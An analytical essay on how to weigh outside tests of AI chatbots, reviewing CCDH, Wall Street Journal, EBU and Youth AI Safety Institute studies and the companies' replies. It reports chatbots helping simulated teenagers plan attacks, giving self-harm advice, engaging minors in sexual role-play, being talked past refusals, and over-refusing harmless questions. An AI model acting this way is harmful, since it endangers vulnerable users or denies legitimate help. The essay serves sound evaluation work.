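# How much weight outside testing of live AI products deserves as evidence

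## What outside testing is and what it can claim

Outside testing of AI products is done by people who do not work for the maker and who see only what users see. They use the consumer app as a customer would and publish the responses. The maker often disputes the result. Suppose a reporter signs up to a chatbot as a 15-year-old, asks about losing weight over several evenings, and on the fourth evening receives a plan for a dangerous fast. The newspaper prints the exchange, and the company replies that the reporter staged the conversation and that real teenagers almost never see such an answer. Both can be right. The exchange shows that the product can give a child this advice, but it does not show how often that happens.

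### A live product is more than a model

The reporter tested a live product, an AI system as the public uses it. The model, the trained network that produces the text, is only one part of that system. Before a user's message reaches the model, the company's software usually adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt. It may also add notes kept from earlier chats, or choose which of several models will answer. Filters can then block or replace what the model writes. The age stated on the account, its subscription and its settings can also affect the response.

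ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, consists almost entirely of such additions. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the product and describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features", not a separate model. (A classifier is a program that sorts content, for instance to flag a dangerous message.) A researcher who queried the underlying model through the API, which lets software reach a model without the consumer app, could have missed the teen product altogether.

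Even inside the right app, a tester can misjudge the state of the account. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. How much the objection weakens the finding depends on how many accounts were in each group. OpenAI's explanation also implies that a teenager who discloses a crisis soon after linking will set off no alert.

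In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared models with the products built on them. They put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. On one test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user, one version of Claude scored 28 points better through the API than on the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API queries did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers could not tell which layer was responsible, or confirm that both routes used the same model version.

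Companies also update models without announcing it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran long simulated conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, and compared some of their October 2025 results with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times more harmful behavior, such as flattery and feeding delusions, than helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October the proportion had reversed but the product name was the same, so a test result needs a date as well.

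### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that answers sometimes still vary because of hardware effects, such as the way graphics chips run calculations in parallel, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

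Wording varies a lot between runs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero, and almost every run produced a new text at 0.7. The outcome can stay the same when the wording changes. When Wang and colleagues asked chat interfaces the same benchmark question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. Long conversations leave more room for divergence, since each answer shapes the next message. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 escalated the emotional tone only mildly on average, but that the spread between conversations was larger than that average. Some of that spread comes from the different scenarios and some from chance.

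An outside tester and an engineer at the company can get different results from the same prompt and both report them accurately. If a product fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1%, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in a hundred attempts and a 95% chance in three hundred. An engineer who reruns the prompt ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

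### Who tests, and what they want to show

Outsiders test AI products partly because they cannot check the companies' own tests. Companies praise their internal test results but do not release evaluations that others could rerun, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

Journalists mostly want to tell the public something about a product it already uses, and they often test how it handles news, their own field. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. They wanted to know whether errors that the BBC had found earlier were isolated or systemic. Journalists' tests can also produce favorable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026),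 an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search engines did so less often, but still most of the time.

Academics tend to want to measure something or find a flaw in how others measure it, as Wang and Kirgis did. Campaign groups want a product or a law to change. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a test with three accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, then recommends what OpenAI and policymakers should do. That motive is a good reason to ask how a group chose its cases, but not to assume it is hostile to the company, because funding can create the opposite incentive. Common Sense Media, for example, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose services it evaluates, as ABC News reported in *Some guardrails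 on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

Ordinary users seldom set out to test anything. They run into a failure and post a screenshot because they want it fixed or want others to know. Their reports can still be right. Users had said on social media that ChatGPT-5 was less flattering than its predecessor, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same when they tested both in the chat app.

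### Four kinds of claim

The most modest claim a test can support is that a product can fail in a given way. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, reported that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after its staff had written about them. One sound case is enough to support an existence claim like this. A sound case has a complete and genuine record, an identified product with known settings, and a standard by which the answer counts as a failure. The standard can be the hardest of these to establish. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave ChatGPT's tutoring mode during study hours that a parent had set. OpenAI confirmed this to Fried but called it intentional, so the only disagreement was over whether the product should allow it.

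A rate claim is about how often the product fails. It needs a defined set of cases, a scoring rule and a count of every attempt, including those that found no failure. The Institute's crisis test nearly meets these requirements. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to some source of help. The Institute found that ChatGPT gave a referral in 74% of those cases after the teen launch.

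That figure describes answers to 201 prompts that the testers chose, not teenagers' real conversations. OpenAI answered that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 during the same period. Both findings can be true, because hotline messages can become more common across all teenage use while referrals become rarer on a fixed list of prompts. The same limit applies to the headline that ChatGPT gave harmful advice "half the time", which Vilcarino (2025) used in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. The Center's researchers had written 20 prompts in advance for each invented teenager, so the half is a share of answers to prompts of that kind.

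Even after 300 attempts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%. A product with a billion weekly users could still fail a great many times at a rate that low.

Some harms cannot be shown by a single case. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argued in *Auditing Algorithms* that one poor recommendation from an online platform may have any number of causes and becomes a problem only as part of a pattern. Discrimination is the standard example, and anyone who alleges it has to count cases.

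A comparison claim is a claim that a product is worse than a rival or than its own earlier version. It needs the same questions and scoring on both sides, and a difference too large for chance to explain. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of all answers in the broadcasters' study had at least one significant problem, and that Gemini's share was 76%, more than double that of the other assistants. To measure change over time, the broadcasters compared only the BBC's new results with its old ones, because the earlier study had covered the BBC alone. The EBU gives a fall from 51% to 37%. Comparing the old 51% with the new 45% would have mixed a change in the assistants with a change in who was asking. An unrepresentative set of questions can distort a comparison less than it distorts a rate, since every product faces the same set, but the ranking holds only for those questions and that way of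 accessing the product. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of their seven systems through the API only partly matched the ranking on the chat websites.

The hardest claim to support is that a particular feature causes the failure, because a tester has to change that feature and hold everything else still. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch of the teen mode, and the share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The Institute warns against blaming the teen mode, because the two rounds of testing came weeks apart and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw within two months makes such a change plausible. The assessment's test of stated age is more reliable. Testers could detect no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to a 13-year-old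 and accounts registered to a 17-year-old, which is fair evidence that stated age within the teen range changes little. Outsiders can run this kind of experiment on any setting that the product shows them. They cannot swap the hidden instructions or the model version, so they will usually need the company's help to support a claim about the cause of a failure deep inside the product.

### Where the rules come from

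Testers of AI products borrow most of their rules from three older practices: civil-rights testing, audits of online platforms, and computer security research. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began using field experiments to study racial discrimination by landlords. Paired testing, which sends out two testers who differ in one trait, comes from that tradition. Sandvig and colleagues applied the method to search engines and recommendation systems as a way to audit online platforms. Computer security research contributed coordinated disclosure, in which testers tell the maker first and publish after an agreed time. It also contributed the idea of a safe harbor, a promise or law that shields good-faith testers. The terms have spread to AI testing faster than the protections have. Stanford HAI reviewed seven leading developers and found that none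 protected outside researchers comprehensively.

Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five types of platform audit, which differ in what the researcher controls.

| Type of audit | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and reads it | Companies keep it secret, and the code alone seldom reveals how it behaves on real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects records of their normal use | Nothing varies under control, so causes stay unclear; samples and memories mislead |
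| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries without acting like a user | Causes stay unclear here too, and the queries may break the terms of service |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Feeds false data into the platform and carries legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people to carry out set tasks | Costs money, unless volunteers do the work |

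They thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising method, and pointed to a website where travelers already pooled their experience to work out how a bidding service set its prices. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later listed audit methods for regulators and added the API audit as a separate method. Code audits are even less promising for language models than for search engines, because a language model's behavior comes from training rather than written rules.

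Most chatbot tests by campaign groups resemble a sock puppet audit done by hand, with a few staff members posing as teenagers. Sandvig and colleagues, who were looking for patterns across many users, doubted that a few research assistants could produce enough data to audit a platform. Their doubt applies to a rate claim based on a handful of conversations, but not to an existence claim, which needs only one.

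## The view that one documented failure is enough to act on

Campaign groups and investigative reporters often hold that a company should act on a grave failure as soon as somebody documents it, even if nobody knows how common it is. When CCDH released a new test of ChatGPT in November 2026, it said, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of the answers in that test were harmful, but by CCDH's reasoning 1% would also have been too many.

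### What one counterexample refutes

A promise that a product will not do something covers every conversation, so one conversation in which the product does it proves the promise false. The tester does not need to count how often this happens. Companies make many such promises and can hardly object to being tested against them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the instruction "Do not encourage or enable self-harm". The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with the Model Spec and found that many broke it.

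How much one documented failure refutes depends on how the company worded its claim. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, so a breach proves that OpenAI missed its aim, not that it lied. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes two kinds of promises from the product's launch. OpenAI promised that parents would get notifications of dangerous chats, and a missing alert counts directly against that promise. It also promised "stronger built-in safety protections", which no single conversation can refute because "stronger" compares the product with what came before. Across more than 4,000 prompts, the Institute also found protections that held up, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

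Reporters sometimes confuse claims that safeguards are reliable with claims that they have improved. Mother Jones (2026) published a simulation in which a reporter came close to telling ChatGPT about a planned mass shooting. The chatbot gave affirmation and tactical ideas before it stopped cooperating. The reporter wanted to know how easy this was, "especially as OpenAI and other companies make claims about ongoing safety improvements". The result disproves any claim that the safeguards reliably stop such a conversation. The reporter would have needed to have the same conversation with an older version to disprove a claim of improvement.

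### Rare failures among very many users

The argument from severity applies even where no promise was made. In its coverage of CCDH's August 2025 test, PBS argued that the stakes are high even if few people use ChatGPT in this way. ChatGPT's scale strengthens the argument. OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT gave dangerous help to one in a thousand of them, 1,200 people would receive it every week.

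Only OpenAI could have made that estimate, because only OpenAI can search its users' conversations. Outsiders can't produce a real-world failure rate. CCDH therefore wants regulators to make companies publish data on harmful prompts, safety violations and how well safeguards work in actual use, and give researchers access to model outputs and internal test logs. This is a good reply to a company that dismisses a finding for lack of a real-world rate while keeping the usage data to itself. But the share of failures in scripted tests still doesn't show how often the product fails in actual use.

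Companies also object that testers behave unlike customers because they press on after a warning or a refusal. Defenders of the tests answer that people in crisis and people planning violence may press on too. OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and Malwarebytes (2026) reports that the suspect opened a second one. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT over a shooting at Florida State University. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) also describes a wrongful-death suit accusing Google's Gemini of pushing a man toward a mass-casualty attack. Much of this is still allegation, and the chats in these cases may look nothing like a tester's script. Still, the cases make it hard to claim that nobody behaves like the test personas, which is roughly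 what Meta suggested when it called a Wall Street Journal test of its chatbots manufactured.

Whether one documented failure is enough also depends on the action being considered. One credible report of a chatbot helping a child plan a suicide is plainly enough for the company to rerun the conversation, which takes minutes, and probably enough for an urgent fix. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing the teen product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. Keeping them off would also take the product away from teenagers it serves well, so the case for doing so depends much more on how often the failures happen.

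### The test of ten chatbots

CCDH and CNN published the most prominent test of this kind in March 2026, with CCDH's report titled *Killer Apps*. Researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Europe, and asked ten popular chatbots for help that an attacker would want. The tests took place in November and December 2025, according to Voronoi, a chart-sharing site.

The researchers wrote 18 scenarios, which covered school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations, and bombings of party offices and synagogues. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they also planted clues to a motive, such as racist or antisemitic remarks. Each conversation had four questions. The first two suggested that the user might have violence in mind, and the last two asked for practical help with a target and a weapon. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots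 Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers ran each combination twice and collected 720 answers. That total fits a count of only the last two answers in each conversation, since 18 scenarios with two answers and two runs make 72 per chatbot.

Coders labelled each answer "assisted" if it gave information that could support an attack, "refused" if the chatbot declined, and "not actionable" if it contained nothing useful. They recorded separately whether the chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. The table gives the results from CCDH's key findings, as reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. It also includes Malwarebytes' figure for ChatGPT. The counts were calculated from the percentages.

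| Chatbot | Main result | Discouragement or encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 72 of 72 answers (100%) | Did not reliably discourage |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 70 of 72 (97%) | Did not reliably discourage |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 44 of 72 (61%) | Occasionally discouraged |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in more than half | Occasionally discouraged |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Assisted in more than half | Did not reliably discourage |
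| Character.AI | Assisted in more than half | Encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in 39 of 72 (54%) | Did not reliably discourage |
| Claude | Refused in 49 of 72 (68%) | Discouraged in 55 of 72 (76%) |

CCDH drew a further conclusion from Claude's refusals. In a presentation of the group's research, Kaun (2026) wrote that "Claude proves that guardrails are technically possible" and added that most companies choose not to use them. The claim that guardrails are possible is also an existence claim, and it is sound. If one chatbot can connect a question about a knife shop with an earlier question about stabbings, other companies cannot say that the task is impossible. The test does not show how many legitimate questions such a cautious chatbot would refuse, because a chatbot that refused every question about maps or knives, whoever asked, would have had a perfect score.

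### What survives the companies' replies

OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said that it mixed refusals with publicly available information. The coding scheme had a separate category for refusals, but one answer can decline one thing and supply another. CNN's article, excerpted on a web forum in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence* (highplainsdem, 2026), described such exchanges. Several chatbots expressed concern and referred the user to mental health support, then gave the locations of schools or political offices, or advice on weapons. If the coders counted a warning followed by a public address as assistance, ChatGPT's 61% partly reflects that rule. Coding eight answers differently would have lowered that figure to exactly half, and CCDH's headline figure from eight chatbots in ten to seven.

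The claim that such failures happen still holds. CCDH recorded ChatGPT giving high school campus maps to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. The maps may well be on the schools' websites, which would limit how much ChatGPT added to what an attacker could find alone. But ChatGPT provided them even though the user had just given it a reason not to.

Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model. That is a fair answer to anyone who claimed in March 2026 that Gemini was still doing this, but it does not rebut the claim that the Gemini available to teenagers in late 2025 did it. A new model also does not guarantee a fix. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had obtained information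 for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots after they initially refused.

Other companies disputed less. Gizmodo reports that Meta and Microsoft said they had put fixes in place, which more or less concedes that there was a problem. Character.AI pointed to the prominent disclaimers around its product. Its chatbot was playing an anime character in the test, and the company may be right that most users would take its lines as fiction. That affects how dangerous the seven encouragements were, but the chatbot still gave them to a user who presented himself as a boy planning an attack.

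### The 1,200 answers from ChatGPT

CCDH's August 2025 test had two parts that press coverage tended to merge. For *Fake Friend*, researchers used accounts for three simulated teenagers to hold conversations of up to two hours in the ChatGPT app about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the 60 scripted prompts from those conversations to the API, 20 times each. They labeled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behavior. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labeled 638 of the 1,200 API answers (53%) harmful.

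The 1,200 responses behind the 53% figure came through the API, with no teenager's account involved, so 53% is not a failure rate for 13-year-olds' accounts. Education Week (2025) mistakenly wrote that the case studies with the fake teenagers "resulted in 1,200 responses from ChatGPT". The app did worse than the API, giving a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts, while the API gave at least one to only 36, even with 20 attempts at each. CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the app made ChatGPT more compliant. The running conversation may also have contributed, since the researchers could rephrase a question after a refusal.

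All 638 harmful answers in CCDH's API test came from the same 36 prompts, which failed in about 89% of their 720 answers. The other 24 prompts never failed in 480 attempts. Imran Ahmed, the group's head, had warned executives not to dismiss the results as "rare misuse", because they were "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". He was right that they were reproducible, since anyone who sent one of the 36 prompts would very probably have seen the failure. But the overall failure rate of 53% mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind the researchers put on the list.

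PBS reported that OpenAI did not directly address the findings. The company said that some conversations begin harmlessly and shift to more sensitive topics, and that it was working to handle them correctly.

### What ordinary users notice

Some scholars also defend evidence from single cases, but on different grounds. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied how "users detect, understand, and interrogate problematic machine behaviors" in daily use. They argued that formal audits can miss problems, because experts test for the ones they can think of, and some appear only when a product is used by people and in situations that its makers did not foresee. Users can notice that an algorithm treats them badly without knowing how it works.

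Twitter's photo cropping is the best-known example. In September 2020, users noticed that the site's automatic previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Others posted their own test pictures, varied the order and background, and argued publicly over the results. Twitter said it had checked the system for bias before release and found none. It then tested again and in 2021 reported that the system departed from equal treatment by 4% in favor of white people and 8% in favor of women. It began to show standard photos uncropped in its apps. The users had found a real bias that the company's experts had missed, but they also made it look much bigger than it was, because the pictures that spread were the most striking ones.

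Later projects still relied on users to notice problems but tried to make the search more systematic. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding further biases in its cropping system, and one went to an entry showing that the system favored Latin script over Arabic in images with text. Lam and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training check a system that scores online comments for toxicity. A user labels a small number of comments, and the software predicts how that person would label thousands more and shows where the system's scores differ from those predictions. The 17 participants in their trial found problems that experts had already reported, as well as less familiar ones, such as the flagging of slurs that minority groups had reclaimed. WeAudit, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps users compare the outputs of generative AI, discuss them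 with others and write reports that developers can act on.

In all these projects, a single odd result is the starting point for further work. That is a more modest position than CCDH's, and it suits harms such as bias, where one case proves little. It suits a suicide plan written for a child less well, because a single case of that already matters.

### From a failure to a headline

One documented failure supports the claim that a product can fail, but people who argue from one failure often publish rates and rankings instead. Ahmed told PBS that ChatGPT's guardrails were "completely ineffective", although 24 of CCDH's 60 prompts had never produced a harmful answer through the API. *Killer Apps* found that eight in ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their answers. Newsroom America's *Center for Countering Digital Hate Tells New York City Council* (2026), on Ahmed's testimony in October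 2026, summarized this as "8 in 10 helped plan violent attacks", omitting the "more than half" threshold. Kaun's slides give 43% for the *Fake Friend* test, but the original report gives 53%.

Ahmed also told the council that OpenAI had called a new model safer and that CCDH's testing had found it worse. For this comparison, CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from the older model. These totals alone do not establish that GPT-5 was worse, because if each answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt might give a firmer result.

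Rankings also depend on which failure the testers count. CCDH called Perplexity and Meta AI the least safe chatbots because they assisted most often, and called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it alone encouraged violence. Claude did best, but 23 of its 72 answers were not refusals. If even one of those gave usable help, Claude fails the standard that safeguards must not fail even once, as Perplexity does. CCDH could praise Claude only because it counted how often each chatbot failed.

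## The view that staged tests say little about ordinary use

Companies whose products fail an outside test tend to reply that hardly anyone uses the product that way. They seldom deny that the exchange took place.

### The companies' case

Google made this argument in May 2024, soon after it gave all American users AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. People were sharing absurd answers, including one to the question of how many rocks to eat. Google replied in *AI Overviews* that practically no one had asked that before the screenshots spread, that many other screenshots were fakes, and that some new searches seemed "aimed at producing erroneous results". It had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview.

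Any product that will answer every kind of question will fail on some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warned in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behavior, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. A determined tester searches for the same extreme cases. If every product has such cases, finding one does not help a parent decide which product to avoid.

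Companies also argue that such cases are a poor guide to what their safety staff should work on, and OpenAI has some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a method in which researchers take recent user conversations, replace the old model's reply with a new model's, and count the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test how well this method forecasts failure rates after launch. For types of failure whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave a better estimate than deliberately challenging prompts in all four comparisons. Four comparisons are few, but they support the companies' position on how often failures occur. Staged failures can still help companies find things to fix. Google made more than a dozen technical changes after studying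 the odd overviews, including limits on satire and on advice from forums.

The companies' last worry is that a fix for a rare case can make the product worse for everyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had none, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Fixes don't always have this effect. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that everyday chats remained broadly comparable with and without safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge only over time. A product can also be too lax and too strict at once. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI joined teenagers in planning dangerous activities but dismissed legitimate requests for support.

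### The Wall Street Journal's test of Meta's chatbots

Meta used the argument about ordinary use against The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025). The Journal had learned that staff in several Meta departments feared the company was not protecting minors from sexual conversations with its chatbots. Over several months, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and with characters users had built on the same technology. It used accounts registered to users of different ages, including some registered to 13-year-olds. In some conversations, the tester began by giving an age and school grade.

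Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual role-play with underage users and sometimes escalated it. Meta AI did so in the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl, although Meta had assured the celebrities whose voices it licensed that it would prevent this. The chatbot often refused or tried to change the subject, but the Journal found that a simple request could regularly overcome this. The article shows that the failure could happen and suggests that it took little effort, but no failure rate can be calculated from it because it does not give the number of conversations that went wrong.

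Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said that the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reported Meta's statement that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days. The figure covered Meta AI and AI Studio, the company's tool for building characters, according to Gülen (2025), in *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users*.

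Meta nevertheless tightened its safeguards. It cut off sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes a follow-up check in which several accounts with under-18 birthdates got only an error page. But in the Journal's last test conversations, Meta AI often still went along with sexual role-play when a user merely said they were underage.

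The changes do not prove the 0.02% wrong, since a company may sensibly fix a failure it believes to be rare. But they do count against the word "hypothetical", because an account registered to a 13-year-old could have these conversations until the Journal approached Meta.

### What Meta's internal documents added

"Manufactured" suggests that the testers forced the product into behavior its makers had tried to prevent. Evidence from inside Meta suggests otherwise. The Journal quoted an employee's note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave their age as 13. The note drew on red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a product fail, so it too shows how easily the failure occurred, not how often. People familiar with the decision also told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The exemption followed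 a 2023 hacking conference where Meta's chatbot had proved harder to lead astray than its rivals but also more boring, the kind of drawback to caution that companies warn about.

In August 2025 Reuters published its review of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot behavior was acceptable when they built and trained the products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called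 the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

After August, some of what the Journal's reporters recorded looked like behavior Meta had allowed, whereas before then a reader could suppose that their persistence had worn down a safeguard. The rules do not explain all of it, because the graphic scenes went well beyond "romantic or sensual", and the document barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also don't show how many teenagers had such conversations. But behavior that the rules permit is less likely to be a fluke than behavior that they forbid. The 0.02% may also be an undercount, because if Meta classed sensual talk with a child as acceptable, it may not have counted that talk as sexual content.

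More documents emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had worried in an email that sexual interactions could be teenagers' dominant use of the companions. Clegg was expressing a concern rather than reporting a measurement, and only about the companions, which may have produced a small part of all the responses in Meta's figure. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents", much as Meta had called the Journal's conversations unrepresentative. The week before, Meta had said it was removing teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

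### Working through the 0.02%

Meta's figure and the Journal's findings are compatible. If the failure happens only in a certain kind of situation, such as romantic role-play, then:

overall failure rate = share of conversations that reach the situation × failure rate once there

The formula also works for responses, which is what Meta counted, as long as both terms use the same unit. If 0.04% of responses to minors come in romantic or sexual role-play and half of those are sexual, the overall rate is 0.04% × 50%, or 0.02%. Sexual responses would then be a tiny share of the total, as Meta said, even though the safeguards regularly gave way, as the Journal said.

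Many other combinations produce the same result. These are invented examples, not estimates:

| Share of responses in the risky situation | Failure rate there | Risky responses per million | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 0.04% | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |

The top row describes a product with in effect no safeguard, while the bottom row describes one where the safeguard almost always works and many teenagers test it. Meta's figure is consistent with both. The Journal's conversations are evidence against the bottom row, at least for the kind of approach its testers used.

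The 0.02% rate also doesn't measure how many teenagers were affected. If each response is an independent draw, a user who receives 500 responses has a 1 − (1 − 0.0002)<sup>500</sup>, or about 10%, chance of seeing at least one sexual response. The responses are almost certainly not independent, because role-play continues from one reply to the next. If sexual responses always came in runs of 20, the 200 in a million would belong to just ten conversations. Fewer teenagers would be affected, though each would see far more sexual responses, and the same user's chance of seeing any would fall to about 0.5%.

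OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. A company could therefore make a problem like this look smaller by reporting the share of messages instead of the share of users.

### Which rate answers which question

The overall rate is the right measure of how much harm a product does in total, whether a new version does less, and which of several common failures to fix first, but it has to come from actual use. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times story, shows the problem with relying on a test instead. Oumi, an AI startup, checked AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from a standard accuracy test and found 85% of the answers correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The story reports an estimate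 of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on the remaining errors and Google's 5 trillion searches a year. That estimate holds only if a large share of searches produce an overview and if overviews are wrong about as often on people's own searches as on the test questions.

Google objected that the test contained errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". This is a good objection to the hourly estimate but a weaker one to the improvement between October and February, because Oumi used the same test both times. Some failures also occur in ordinary use. A data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview said there were no credible reports of his death, above a link to an article about it.

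The overall rate is a seriously flawed measure of safety because it also depends on everything else people do with the product. If teenagers asked Meta AI enough homework questions to double its total responses, the rate would fall from 0.02% to 0.01% even though no conversation had become safer.

The failure rate within a risky situation shows whether a safeguard works when someone needs it. This rate matters most to parents whose child is likely to end up in that situation, and in cases of misuse, where an attacker creates the situation on purpose. OpenAI measures it with more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In October 2025, its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of them, up from 77%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. Multiplying that share by the two failure rates, 23% and 9%, gives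 about 115 failures per million messages before the update and 45 after it. Both look negligible as percentages of all messages, but the update removed more than half of the failures.

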